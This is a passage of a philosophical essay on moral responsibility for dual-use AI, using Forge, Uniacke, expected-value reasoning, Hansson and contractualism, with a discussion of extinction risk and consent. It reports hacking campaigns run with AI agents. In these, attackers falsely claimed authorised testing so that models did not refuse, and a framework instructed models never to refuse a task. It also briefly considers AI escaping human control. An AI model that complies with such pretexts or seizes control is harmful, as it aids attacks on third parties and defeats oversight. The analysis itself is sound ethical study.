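John Forge offers a narrower definition in the same collection. He counts an item, which may be knowledge, a technology or a physical object, as dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that people can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that it will end up in an improvised one. Weapons development must not be its intended or primary purpose. His example is ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertiliser and bombers use in explosives. The definition doesn't specify how high the risk must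 be, and it covers only weapons. A program for breaking into computers might count as a weapon, but a forged letter from a bank surely doesn't. Forge allows that the definition could include other harmful activities, though he expects more disagreement about them. A definition for AI has to include them, since fraud and cyberattacks make up much of the misuse on record.

Others dispute what makes a thing dual use. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, distinguishes three positions. Determinists look to the properties of the thing, intentionalists to the purposes of whoever uses it, and social contextualists to its setting. On the intentionalist account, nearly anything can be dual use, even a coffee machine, if somebody decides to hurt people with it. Hähnel prefers the contextualist account, with elements of the other two. He classes the risk from language models as indirect, unlike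 the risk from gene editing, which a person can use directly to make a dangerous organism.

### How the dilemma differs from double effect

Suzanne Uniacke, writing in the same collection, thinks double effect fits this situation poorly, although it seems suited to a researcher who intends something good and foresees something bad. Her ordinary case of double effect is a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. The driver can swerve to avoid the oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing, but she will then hit a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. She knows roughly what will happen if she swerves, she can't prevent it, and she causes the harm herself.

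Douglas's biologist knows much less than the driver. She may have no idea how probable an attack is, and it will happen only if someone else later decides to do wrong. Fuller statements of double effect give more weight to a certain harm than to a probable one, so if she can't estimate the probability, she doesn't know how much weight to give the harm. She must also decide how far her own choice should allow for another adult's free choice, which the driver doesn't have to do.

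Uniacke doesn't conclude that another person's involvement takes a case outside double effect altogether. If the driver will hit the pedestrian only because a bystander is about to jostle him into the road, she still has to take the pedestrian into account before she swerves.

### Answering for more than one intends

The simplest reply is that only the wrongdoer is responsible. This follows from the standard view, which Mackie called the straight rule of moral responsibility. Forge thinks this view became a kind of orthodoxy without a convincing argument, though he can see its appeal. People explain their actions by stating their intentions, so it is easy to think they are responsible only for what they intend.

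Forge tests the view on a scientist who works on reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. The work can produce new fuel for power stations and help dispose of hazardous waste, but it can also produce material for nuclear weapons. She says she does it for better fuel and less waste, so on the standard view she is not responsible for the weapons. Forge suggests a fuller answer, in which she adds that she knew about the weapons and that they made no difference to her choice. The weapons are then part of her own explanation of her decision, so she can hardly call them irrelevant.

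On Forge's "wide view", scientists are responsible for what they intend, what they foresee, and what they should have foreseen. Responsibility for things that never crossed someone's mind needs a special justification, which Forge bases on the person's role. A railway guard has to check that the carriage doors are closed before the train leaves. If he forgets and a passenger falls out, he is responsible, while a traveller on the platform who also failed to notice the open door is not. Forge argues that scientists have a similar role because their work affects other people profoundly, and that this role obliges them to look ahead.

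Scientists can sometimes foresee harmful uses of their research. Forge agrees that Newton could not have known all the applications of gravitation, but physicists in 1939 and 1940 could see that publishing everything they knew about the uranium nucleus might well spur Nazi Germany to work harder on a bomb. Forge calls the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie irresponsible for publishing nuclear data against the urging of his colleague Leo Szilard, even though the data were wrong and German scientists seem to have taken no interest in them. He also points out that scientists who apply for money already have to predict the useful applications of their work, and he sees no reason why they couldn't list the harmful ones too. Companies that raise money on forecasts of what their AI systems will do for customers have even less basis for claiming that they can't foresee how those systems will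 be used.

Forge combines the wide view with a strict moral code that requires people to avoid causing harm but only encourages them to do good. A researcher whose project has a known harmful use must therefore justify it as if that use were her main purpose, and she may cite the good use only if it prevents harm, as disposing of nuclear waste does. An AI company could cite the security flaws its model finds before criminals do, and perhaps better medical diagnosis, but not the hour a day the model saves an office worker. This is hard to accept as a general rule. People tolerate cars, which kill pedestrians and carry bank robbers, largely because cars are convenient, and few think this is a moral mistake. But Forge's account of what people are responsible for doesn't depend on his account of what can justify it, and his account of responsibility is much more persuasive.

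### Uniacke's two conditions

Uniacke reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a person has supplied to the wrongdoer. In one example, someone takes a job as a bartender, knowing that however careful she is, she will almost certainly one day serve a customer who then drives drunk and perhaps kills somebody. She doesn't want this to happen, and she doesn't know when it will or who will do it. The customer will do the driving, and he might have got drunk without her. Uniacke thinks this is probably the closest in structure to dual use of the examples she considers.

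She contrasts it with a case of duress, in which the Gestapo threatens to torture an innocent hostage unless a woman reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. The woman foresees that the hostage will be tortured if she stays silent, but her silence doesn't give the Gestapo the means to torture anyone, whereas the bartender's drinks do help to make the customer drunk.

Uniacke concludes from such cases that a person is responsible for harm somebody else does if she can reasonably foresee that he will do it and her own action gives him the means or the opportunity. By "responsible" Uniacke means that the person has to take the harm into account before she acts, that others may call her to account for it, and that she bears some of the blame unless she has a justification or an excuse. This doesn't make her as guilty as the wrongdoer. Uniacke presents these two conditions as sufficient, not necessary,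 so someone who doesn't meet them may still be responsible.

Everyone has some duty to prevent harm, but Uniacke concludes that the duty is stronger for someone who has provided the means. If a man who has had nine whiskies picks up his car keys, another customer should perhaps say something to him. The bartender who poured the whiskies should do a good deal more, such as refusing him a tenth and calling a taxi. Her stronger duty is to take trouble to prevent the harm, and it doesn't require her to give up her job or stop serving alcohol to everybody.

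Someone who accepts the standard view will say that the drunk driver's free choice comes between the bartender's drink and the crash. Douglas lists this among the possible reasons for giving less weight to misuse, since a scientist whose work ends up in a biological weapon would be at most an accomplice. This is a fair reason to blame the scientist less than the attacker, but accomplices are still responsible for what they contributed. Blaming one person more also doesn't mean blaming another less, just as a court that criticises the bartender doesn't shorten the drunk driver's sentence.

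The mousepox experiment shows how the conditions apply in science. The deadliness of the virus surprised the scientists, so they could not reasonably have foreseen at the start that their work would supply a means of making a worse smallpox, unless one thinks they should have known. By the time they published, they knew that the virus had killed every vaccinated mouse, as *Dual-use decision making* reports. Under the conditions, they are therefore more responsible for publishing than for doing the experiment. Even when they published, they could foresee only that somebody might misuse the methods, whereas the bartender can be nearly sure that somebody will drive drunk.

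### Hackers and their suppliers

AI companies are often closer to the bartender's position. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) describes a later company report covering December 2025 to August 2026. State-backed hackers, criminal groups and lone activists had all tried to misuse Anthropic's tools. One group with links to Russia had used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Anthropic said it had disrupted the activity in each case and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects, so it is difficult for outsiders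 to judge how well the safeguards work.

A hacking campaign that came to light in October 2026 involved several suppliers. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was searching the web for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source program that directs AI agents towards a goal. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) gives his account of finding about two dozen copies in malicious use and watching the hackers at work. One Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, according to The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, and the agents did nearly all the rest. Fagerland estimated the cost at roughly $5,000, or about $50 for each successful break-in,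 but no one has confirmed this figure. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken.

Fagerland thought that the hacker had probably combined Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* adds that this is very difficult to determine. If he is right, Anthropic may have supplied the program that carried out the steps, while DeepSeek supplied the model that chose them and Cairn's creator supplied the software that kept the process running. The hacker needed all of these, so each supplier seems to meet the condition about means. On Uniacke's account, each supplier answers for its own contribution, so nobody needs to work out which one was decisive.

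### Whether a developer's warnings make misuse foreseeable

A company that has published a report on how hackers used its model can't deny that it expects more hackers to use it. It doesn't matter that the company can't tell which customers they will be, any more than it matters that a bartender can't tell which of hers will drive drunk.

Other warnings are weaker evidence of foresight. A company that can't rule out that its model would help novices make biological weapons foresees only that it might. Read strictly, Uniacke's condition requires that the supplier can foresee that another person will do the harm. AI-assisted hacking now meets that standard, but an AI-assisted epidemic doesn't clearly meet it. A company should still attend to the risk of an epidemic. Uniacke's conditions are not meant to cover every case of responsibility, and grave but unlikely harms are better covered by a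 different principle, one about exposing people to a chance of harm.

If publishing a warning makes a company responsible, a company that never tests its models and publishes nothing seems to be better off. Forge's wide view removes this advantage, because on that view a guard who never checks the doors is no less responsible than one who saw that a door was open. Rivals can also read published warnings, so after November 2025 any company that sold a similar programming agent had reason to expect hackers among its users, whether or not it had caught one.

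Some of these warnings may be advertising, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. But a company that doesn't believe its own warnings is misleading the public, which is hardly a defence, and there is now plenty of evidence of the danger from other sources. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) covers an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 warning that hackers had been using one open-source agent program against banks, government bodies, hospitals and others since at least August. Google's analysts also found a system that drafted and launched attacks on newly announced flaws with no human involved.

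A company does not fulfil its duty simply by giving a warning, just as a bartender can't put up a sign about drunk driving and then pour a customer's tenth whisky. But some warnings do help to prevent harm. Martin notes that Anthropic's report included technical details that security teams can use to recognise the attackers, a contribution that a general statement about the dangers of AI does not make.

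### The tool-maker's reply

Computer manufacturers and carmakers aren't held responsible when hackers and bank robbers use their products. Cairn's creator has defended the program with a similar argument, saying in a statement quoted in *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* that Cairn was never a hacking tool and that using it as one is "entirely up to the user".

A carmaker seems to meet both of Uniacke's conditions, because it can foresee that some robbers will drive to banks and it supplies the cars. This may show that her conditions are too broad, but it is more plausible that the carmaker does have the modest kind of responsibility she describes and fulfils it easily. Its defence is that millions of people drive for ordinary reasons, that getaway cars add little to the world's robberies, and that it has no practical way to stop robbers from driving without stopping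 everyone else. If someone invented a cheap part that prevented only robbers from starting the engine, people would soon expect carmakers to fit it. So whether AI developers can use the same defence depends on how closely their circumstances resemble the carmaker's.

The generality of AI models is the strongest point in the developers' favour. The same model translates letters, corrects homework and repairs software, and a developer can't easily remove its ability to find security flaws without also making it worse at fixing them. Cairn is a general-purpose program too. But generality is a matter of degree, and a supplier can choose to make a model more specialised. A company that trains a model specially to break into networks, for sale to security firms, is more like a maker of lock picks than a carmaker. Its trade is legitimate, but people would expect it to ask who its customers are.

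Small design choices can matter too. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers in an earlier campaign had added hacking skills to Cairn that the public version lacks. This helps Cairn's creator, who can't answer for every change that strangers make. But Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) also mentions that Cairn's standard instructions already tell the AI model never to refuse a task. Whoever included that instruction made one of the choices that the creator now leaves entirely to the user.

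The biggest weakness in the carmaker analogy is that many AI developers keep control of their models. A carmaker has no say over a car once somebody has driven it away, but these models run on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can check each request for signs of crime and close accounts. Such a developer is more like the bartender, who pours every drink, than the carmaker. Anthropic has shown that it can identify and cut off hackers, though sometimes only after they have done damage.

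A company that watches its customers closely enough to catch every criminal also reads much of what honest customers write, and criminals can still hide behind somebody else's account. Mandiant, Google's security arm, dealt with several attacks in 2026 in which intruders broke into companies' cloud accounts and used up the AI services those companies were paying for. The worst attack cost the victim $1 million before anyone stopped it. Intruders also resell such access, so a developer may see only a respectable customer whose usage has suddenly jumped.

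A developer that publishes its model's files for anyone to download gives up this control, and afterwards it can do no more to prevent misuse than a carmaker can. But it could foresee this when it decided to publish, so its duty to prevent misuse applies to that decision and to whatever safeguards it builds in beforehand. There may be good reasons to publish, such as letting independent scientists study the model or small firms run it cheaply. Those reasons can justify a release, but the developer can't use its later inability to intervene as an excuse, because it brought that about.

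Developers, unlike carmakers, can also train their product to decline certain requests. In the campaign that Unit 42 examined, the attackers carried out 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and broke into or took data from 10 of them. They used models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese company. The attackers falsely claimed that the work was authorised security testing, and neither company's models refused. A human consultant could telephone the client to check such a claim, but a model usually has only the text it is given, and a security tester and a criminal may write the same request.

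Despite this difficulty, a developer can check a customer's identity and business before allowing that kind of work, much as pharmacies have long done with buyers of dangerous drugs. The checks will inconvenience some honest testers, and a determined liar will sometimes pass them. But Uniacke's stronger duty is to try to prevent the harm, which doesn't require perfect checks.

Finally, a car only takes the robber to the bank, but the agents in these campaigns carried out much of the crime themselves. Unit 42 concluded that they increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication. The flaws were familiar, and one person or a small team tried to break into 19 organisations within two weeks. An AI agent is therefore more like hired labour than a vehicle, although nobody can punish it as they could a hired burglar. A company that has been warned of such misuse may keep selling this labour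 if the benefits are large enough and it takes proper care to limit the harm. But it will sometimes notice that a particular customer is using its agents to break into a teachers' union or a hospital. If it then keeps the account open, it is knowingly supplying a burglar, which goes beyond foreseeing that someone will misuse its product.

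## When exposing people to a chance of harm is wrong

A company that sells a capable model can be nearly sure that some customers will use it to commit fraud, but it knows only that one of them might start an epidemic, or that a later model might escape human control. In risking these less certain harms, the company is like a roofer who tips a brick over the edge without looking. Before condemning him, most people would want to know how busy the street was, why he needed to clear the roof, and whether the people below had any say. Philosophers disagree about how to combine these considerations. Their accounts are easiest to compare when someone can roughly estimate the probabilities, which isn't always possible with AI.

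### Adding up expected deaths

On the simplest account, a risk is worth taking if its expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is at least as high as that of any alternative. Thomas Douglas applies this to dual-use research in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid. He imagines a scientist deciding whether to find out how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. He gives the knowledge a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. He treats the two outcomes as independent and assumes that neither will happen if she drops the project.

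| Outcome | Probability | Net lives saved | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 47.5% | 5,000 | 2,375 |
| Attack only | 2.5% | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Both | 2.5% | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 47.5% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to −2,500, so the project would cause a net loss of 2,500 lives on average, while dropping it would cause none. She should drop it, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack.

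On the same figures, if p is the chance of the vaccine and q the chance of the attack, the project saves 5,000p lives on average and loses 100,000q. It is worth doing only if q is less than p/20, because the attack would kill twenty times as many people as the vaccine would save. With a 50% chance of a vaccine, the chance of an attack must stay below 2.5%, half of what Douglas supposes. With a 10% chance of a vaccine, it must stay below 0.5%. So a scientist who says only that an attack is very unlikely hasn't yet defended her project, because the benefit may be unlikely too.

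Her aims don't affect this calculation, so someone who did the same work hoping for the attack, with the same chances, would get the same answer. Douglas suggests that people who think intention matters could keep the method but weight each outcome by whether the agent intended it, as well as by its probability. He gives no figures, but suppose an unintended death counts for only a fraction w of a life that the scientist means to save. The project then passes only if the attack is less likely than p/(20w). If w is one, intentions make no difference. If w is one half, the limit rises to a tenth of the vaccine's chance, and the project in Douglas's example exactly breaks even. If w is zero, as on the pure intent-based view, every well-meant project passes, however dangerous it is.

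To use the formula, anyone who gives weight to intention has to say how much. Many defenders of double effect would dislike this, since they think intended harm is a special kind of wrong, not an ordinary harm that counts for more. It is also awkward to tell people who might die in the attack that their deaths count for less because the scientist meant well, when their lives are worth the same either way. The best reply is probably that the fraction measures the strength of her reason not to contribute to their deaths, not the value of their lives.

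Douglas considers other objections to the method. A count of lives leaves out losses such as the privacy that people give up to new security measures after an attack. People who do the calculation themselves may exaggerate outcomes that affect them personally, and they tend to underestimate harm to very large numbers of people. He suggests that a committee of experts could do the calculation instead, or that whoever does it could give extra weight to the worst outcomes. He also allows that it may be reasonable to avoid risk for its own sake. If publishing a finding is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, its expected value is zero, the same as keeping it secret, but many people would keep it secret.

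None of these adjustments accounts for who gains and who loses. Suppose the vaccine would save people in the country that paid for the research, while any attack would happen in another. The total is the same as if the same people stood to gain and to lose.

### Rights against risk

Someone in the country that would suffer the attack might say that the scientist has no right to gamble with her life, whatever the total. This complaint fits the work of the philosopher Robert Nozick. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) opens with the claim that individuals have rights and that there are things no person or group may do to them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* notes. But a right not to be killed doesn't settle whether others may do things that only might kill. In *Rights, Restitution, and Risk* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson considered whether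 a person has a right only against harm or also against the risk of it.

An absolute right against risk would forbid driving. Limiting the right to risks above a certain size would avoid this, but any particular limit would be arbitrary, and size isn't the only thing that matters. A surgeon may expose a patient to a 5% chance of death if the operation is the patient's best hope and he agrees to it. But it is wrong to point a revolver with a million chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pull the trigger for fun, even though the danger to her is smaller than many she accepts every week.

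Nozick devotes a chapter to this problem, which Reason's review of his book, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, describes as a partial theory of acts that risk violating rights. He imagines a society without a state, in which one agency protects most people while a few independents insist on enforcing their own rights. The independents expose everyone nearby to the risk of open conflict, or at least to the fear of it. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he concludes that the agency must forbid them to do this but must also compensate them. If the same principle applied to AI, a government could stop a company from training a dangerous model but might have to pay for part of its loss. But few people would pay the man with the revolver to put it away, so whether compensation is owed presumably depends on how normal and useful the forbidden activity is.

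Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) offers a more general answer. It starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Other people may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Traffic can meet this condition. Drivers endanger a pedestrian, but they also bring her ambulances and fresh food, and on other days she may be a driver herself. The man with the revolver can't meet it, because his game doesn't benefit the stranger.

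Hansson's criterion is stricter than expected value in that it requires an arrangement to benefit the people it puts at risk. Suppose that fumes from a medicine factory kill one villager a year and that its medicines save ten people in a distant city. The factory saves more people than it kills, but the arrangement doesn't benefit the villagers. To meet the criterion, the owners would have to make it benefit them, perhaps by cleaning up the fumes or by giving the villagers a clinic that saves more of them than the fumes kill.

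The forewarned company faces a similar demand. Its customers get a useful assistant in return for some risk of fraud. A retired woman who has never used a chatbot may get only the fraudulent phone calls, so the company should be able to say how she benefits too. It might point out that her bank uses the same models to detect fraud, or that they help her doctor make fewer mistakes.

The hard part of applying the criterion is deciding how large the system is. If the system is modern technology as a whole, nearly everyone alive is better off for it, and a company could defend almost any product as a small part of something beneficial. Few products that affect the public would meet the criterion if each were treated as its own system, because few benefit everyone they endanger. A middle option is to treat a group of activities that carry similar risks and share the same rules as one system, such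 as road traffic or the sale of AI models. Even then, a company can't cite the benefits of cancer research to defend a model that does no research.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Hansson's criterion requires considering each person separately, and so does contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. People raise their complaints as individuals, so many small complaints don't add up to a large one. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering very painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Saving him requires interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, so the station must interrupt the match, however many people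 are watching.

Risk makes this harder, because nobody knows in advance who will have the strongest complaint. Contractualists can judge an act by each person's prospects beforehand (the ex ante approach) or by the outcomes people end up with (the ex post approach). The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach. In his main example, which Rüger (2018) sets out in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* before criticising him, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines.

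- The crippling vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of the child's legs.
- The chancy vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- The selective vaccine leaves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already name, because of their genes.

On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, Rüger puts life with a paralysed leg at 8. The crippling vaccine therefore gives a girl called Ann 8, and the chancy one gives her 9.99 on average. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose the chancy vaccine, and so would every other child's guardian. If Ann dies, the doctors can still say they did what was best for her given what they knew. They couldn't say this to the 1,000 named children, so on Frick's view they may not use the selective vaccine when the crippling one is available.

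If we judge by outcomes instead, the doctors should choose the crippling vaccine. About 1,000 children will almost certainly die if they choose the chancy vaccine, and each will lose far more than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick objects that this treats the chancy vaccine and the selective vaccine alike. He thinks knowing that someone will die is different from knowing that a particular person will die.

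Rüger replies with a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. Those boxes will stop the bullets, but splinters will permanently disfigure the occupants, reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that he must spare her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's life has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, the bystander should then let the person in the weak box die. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make this difference, and he thinks the result is the kind of trade that contractualists wanted to rule out.

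Frick acknowledges a different difficulty. A miner is trapped, and the money for his rescue could instead make the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue the trapped man because nobody else's claim is as strong. With 1,000 other miners, the money would save 20 lives on average, and Frick admits that a strict comparison of prospects, which would still favor the trapped man, then goes too far. He therefore supplements contractualism with a separate concern for people's overall wellbeing.

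Steuwer offers a way between them. He judges by prospects, but he thinks ignorance doesn't weaken the complaint of someone whose fate is already settled. If a chemical will kill the one Californian with a particular genetic predisposition, she has a complaint against certain death, even if no one knows who she is. If a truly random device will pick the victim later, each Californian has only a small complaint. This also seems to handle the case of Rüger's villain, because someone is already in the weak box.

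Companies may face both kinds of risk. Suppose a chatbot is bound to worsen the condition of users who have a rare psychiatric vulnerability. The company can't identify these users, but on Steuwer's view they have a stronger complaint than the tiny one an average user has, so the company can't simply say that the product was a good bet for everyone.

### One per cent of eight billion people

These accounts disagree most sharply when everyone is at risk. Suppose a project would expose each of roughly 8 billion people to a 1% chance of death. In one version, each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. In the other, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance that no one does.

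| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99% |
| Chance that everybody dies | Practically zero | 1% |
| Likely number of survivors | About 7.92 billion | 8 billion or none |

The average death toll is the same whether the risks are independent or shared. But if they are independent, the toll will almost certainly be within 100,000 of 80 million, whereas a toll of 80 million is impossible if the risk is shared.

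Someone who is neutral about risk and counts only the deaths of people now alive should consider the versions equally bad, and neither project may then go ahead unless it does more good than saving 80 million lives would. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, as Douglas suggests, makes the shared risk worse, and counting future generations makes it far worse. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. A 1% chance of losing them all is an average loss of 100 trillion lives, while in the independent version the survivors would carry on. Häggström calls this an impractical detour when AI may threaten people who are alive today.

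Whether 80 million people chosen at random die or there is a 1% chance that everyone dies, each person faces the same 1% risk, so the two cases look the same in terms of rights. On Hansson's criterion, the organisers would have to show that each person gains enough to make up for that risk. If 80 million people die, the survivors can support the bereaved families and punish anyone who lied about the danger, but if everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation. A person who accepts many everyday risks because the law will help her family if she is unlucky therefore has no such reason to accept a risk of everyone dying together.

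For contractualists, the answer depends on which approach they take. Suppose the project would free everyone from lifelong back pain, and that for each person the relief is only just worth a 1% chance of death. On Frick's approach, nobody has good reason to complain in either version, so both gambles are permissible unless he again appeals to overall wellbeing.

If we judge by outcomes, the independent version is wrong, because about 80 million people are practically certain to die to spare others from back pain. But the shared version may be permissible. Steuwer shows this with a gas that has a one in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. On his version of the ex post approach, a victim's complaint counts in proportion to how likely it is that there will be such a victim. Even the worst-off person will probably survive the gas, so she, like everyone else, can complain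 only of a tiny chance of death. Likewise, everyone's complaint against the shared 1% risk is only 1% as strong as a complaint against certain death. So the approach that was stricter about the vaccines is more lenient about a 1% risk of extinction than about 80 million scattered deaths.

Steuwer thinks his example forces people who judge by outcomes to give up something they want to keep. They could add up the small complaints against the gas, but then it is hard to see why they shouldn't also add up the football viewers' complaints against rescuing Jones. Or they could stop treating cases with the same number of expected deaths alike. Both options are uncomfortable, though some people may be happy with the second because they would rather take a 99% chance that nobody dies than accept 80 million certain deaths.

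Contractualists also leave losses that belong to nobody in particular out of both calculations. As Rüger explains, a person can reject a principle only for personal reasons, and the end of humanity is more than the sum of what each person would lose by dying. Scanlon intended his theory to cover only what people owe to each other, so a contractualist can still think that extinction would be terrible for other reasons. But she then needs another principle to determine how much those reasons count. Expected value has the advantage here because it can include these impersonal losses.

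Fraud that customers commit with an AI model resembles the independent risks, because it affects people separately and the company can be practically certain that there will be victims even if each person's risk is small. An AI system that seized control of the world would resemble the shared risk. A developer that judges only by what is likely to happen will worry about fraud but hardly at all about losing control, because on most days the most likely number of deaths from losing control is zero.

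### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström begins with a taxi taking a passenger and two close relatives towards a bridge that is starting to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse. He compares this choice with the one facing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in August 2025, when the company was about to release GPT-5. Altman wanted to give many millions of people a useful product, but had to weigh that against the risk of disaster from an AI capable of taking control from humans and inclined to do so.

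Häggström lists three differences between the taxi driver's case and Altman's. First, nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of harm from AI. Second, GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but its failure could kill 8 billion people instead of four. Third, the driver asks his passengers, while Altman asked few or none of the people whose lives were at risk. He thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

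His point about consent is strong, but the difference in stakes is less clear. The bridge is an easy case because five minutes are worth almost nothing, whereas AI optimists think they are offering much more than a minor convenience. They would compare the taxi to an ambulance. A dying patient might well want the driver to jump the gap if the hospital is on the other side, and on Frick's approach the driver could justify the jump to him. The driver couldn't justify it to two healthy people he had picked up on the way.

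Much therefore depends on who needs the benefit. Suppose advanced AI would find treatments that cut a sick old man's chance of dying in the next ten years from 40% to 20%. He would gain from the project even if it carried a 1% risk of killing everyone. A healthy ten-year-old with almost no chance of dying in that time could gain almost nothing comparable so soon. She might gain when she is older, but only if the benefit would not have come anyway by some safer route. Considering only their average gain would leave out her complaint, which contractualists and Hansson would take into account.

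Whether a gamble was reasonable depends on what people knew when they took it, so the outcome of the GPT-5 release doesn't settle who was right. The model did not take over the world, but most drivers who jumped a gap with a 1% risk of crashing would not crash either. One safe release is also very weak evidence about the size of the risk, since a safe release would be likely whether the chance of disaster was one in a million or one in twenty.

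Häggström then asks how small the probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. A one in a million chance that a model kills everyone means 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses has long troubled decision theorists. At a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> he wouldn't object at all, since he probably runs a larger risk of starting a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street.

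The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter", named after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil, as the highest chance of extinction they would accept. His own is 2%, mainly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't state his, but he puts the present risk well above 10% and thinks developers should have to show that it is small. Many researchers would dispute his estimate, but his view that developers must produce the evidence doesn't depend on it. Similarly, the driver who wants to jump the bridge should check the gap, rather than leave his passengers to prove that he will fall short.

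He also warns against using up the whole 2% on each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance that humanity survived 35 of them would be just under a half, and releases from every company count towards the 35. In practice the risks are unlikely to be independent, because developers use similar methods and may all be making the same mistake. That would make the total risk smaller than this calculation suggests, but it would also mean that a run of safe releases gives less reassurance about a much more powerful model. A company that asks only whether its next model is acceptable ignores how the risk accumulates over successive releases.

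### What could stand in for consent

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has made a similar accusation more bluntly. In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that governments neglect their duty if they let private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* reports that he thinks the heads of the largest AI companies understand the danger. TeamDay's interview summary, *Stuart Russell*, reports his complaint that they were doing it "without our permission".

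The comparison with Russian roulette is less exaggerated than it sounds if one accepts some of the industry's own figures. One bullet in six chambers gives a chance of about 17%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. However, his figure isn't an estimate for any one model, and a civilisational catastrophe need not kill everyone. The figure is also one man's judgement, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, another of Hansson's papers, points out that the possibility that experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk for everyone else.

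The objection that people haven't agreed to the risk would remain even if the risk were much smaller. A climber who accepts a 1% chance of death to reach a summit wrongs nobody else on the mountain, but if he drags a stranger up with him, he wrongs her, even if the view is worth the risk. This is the strongest argument against the developers, because it doesn't depend on an exact estimate of the danger.

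But taken literally, the demand for consent would rule out too much. Häggström, drawing on Hansson, explains that if everyone had a veto, nobody could carry out any project that affects many people, and technological progress would stop. Anything weaker than a veto leaves people unable to opt out, so Hansson wouldn't call it informed consent. Railways and power stations created new dangers for people who never agreed to them, yet hardly anyone now thinks that a single objector should have been able to stop them from being built. A patient who hopes that AI will cure her could also complain that nobody asked her about a pause in AI development. Her complaint is weaker, since a pause leaves her illness as it was while a developer creates a new danger, but it isn't negligible.

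Developers already have their customers' agreement. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms may consent to some risk to himself, such as bad advice, but he can't consent for his neighbours, so his agreement doesn't justify exposing them to a risk of an epidemic. The company's owners and staff can also consent only for themselves. They face the same danger as everyone else, which some people find reassuring, but they expect far larger rewards in money, influence and scientific fame. A gamble that is good for them may therefore still be bad for a farmer who will never hear of the company.

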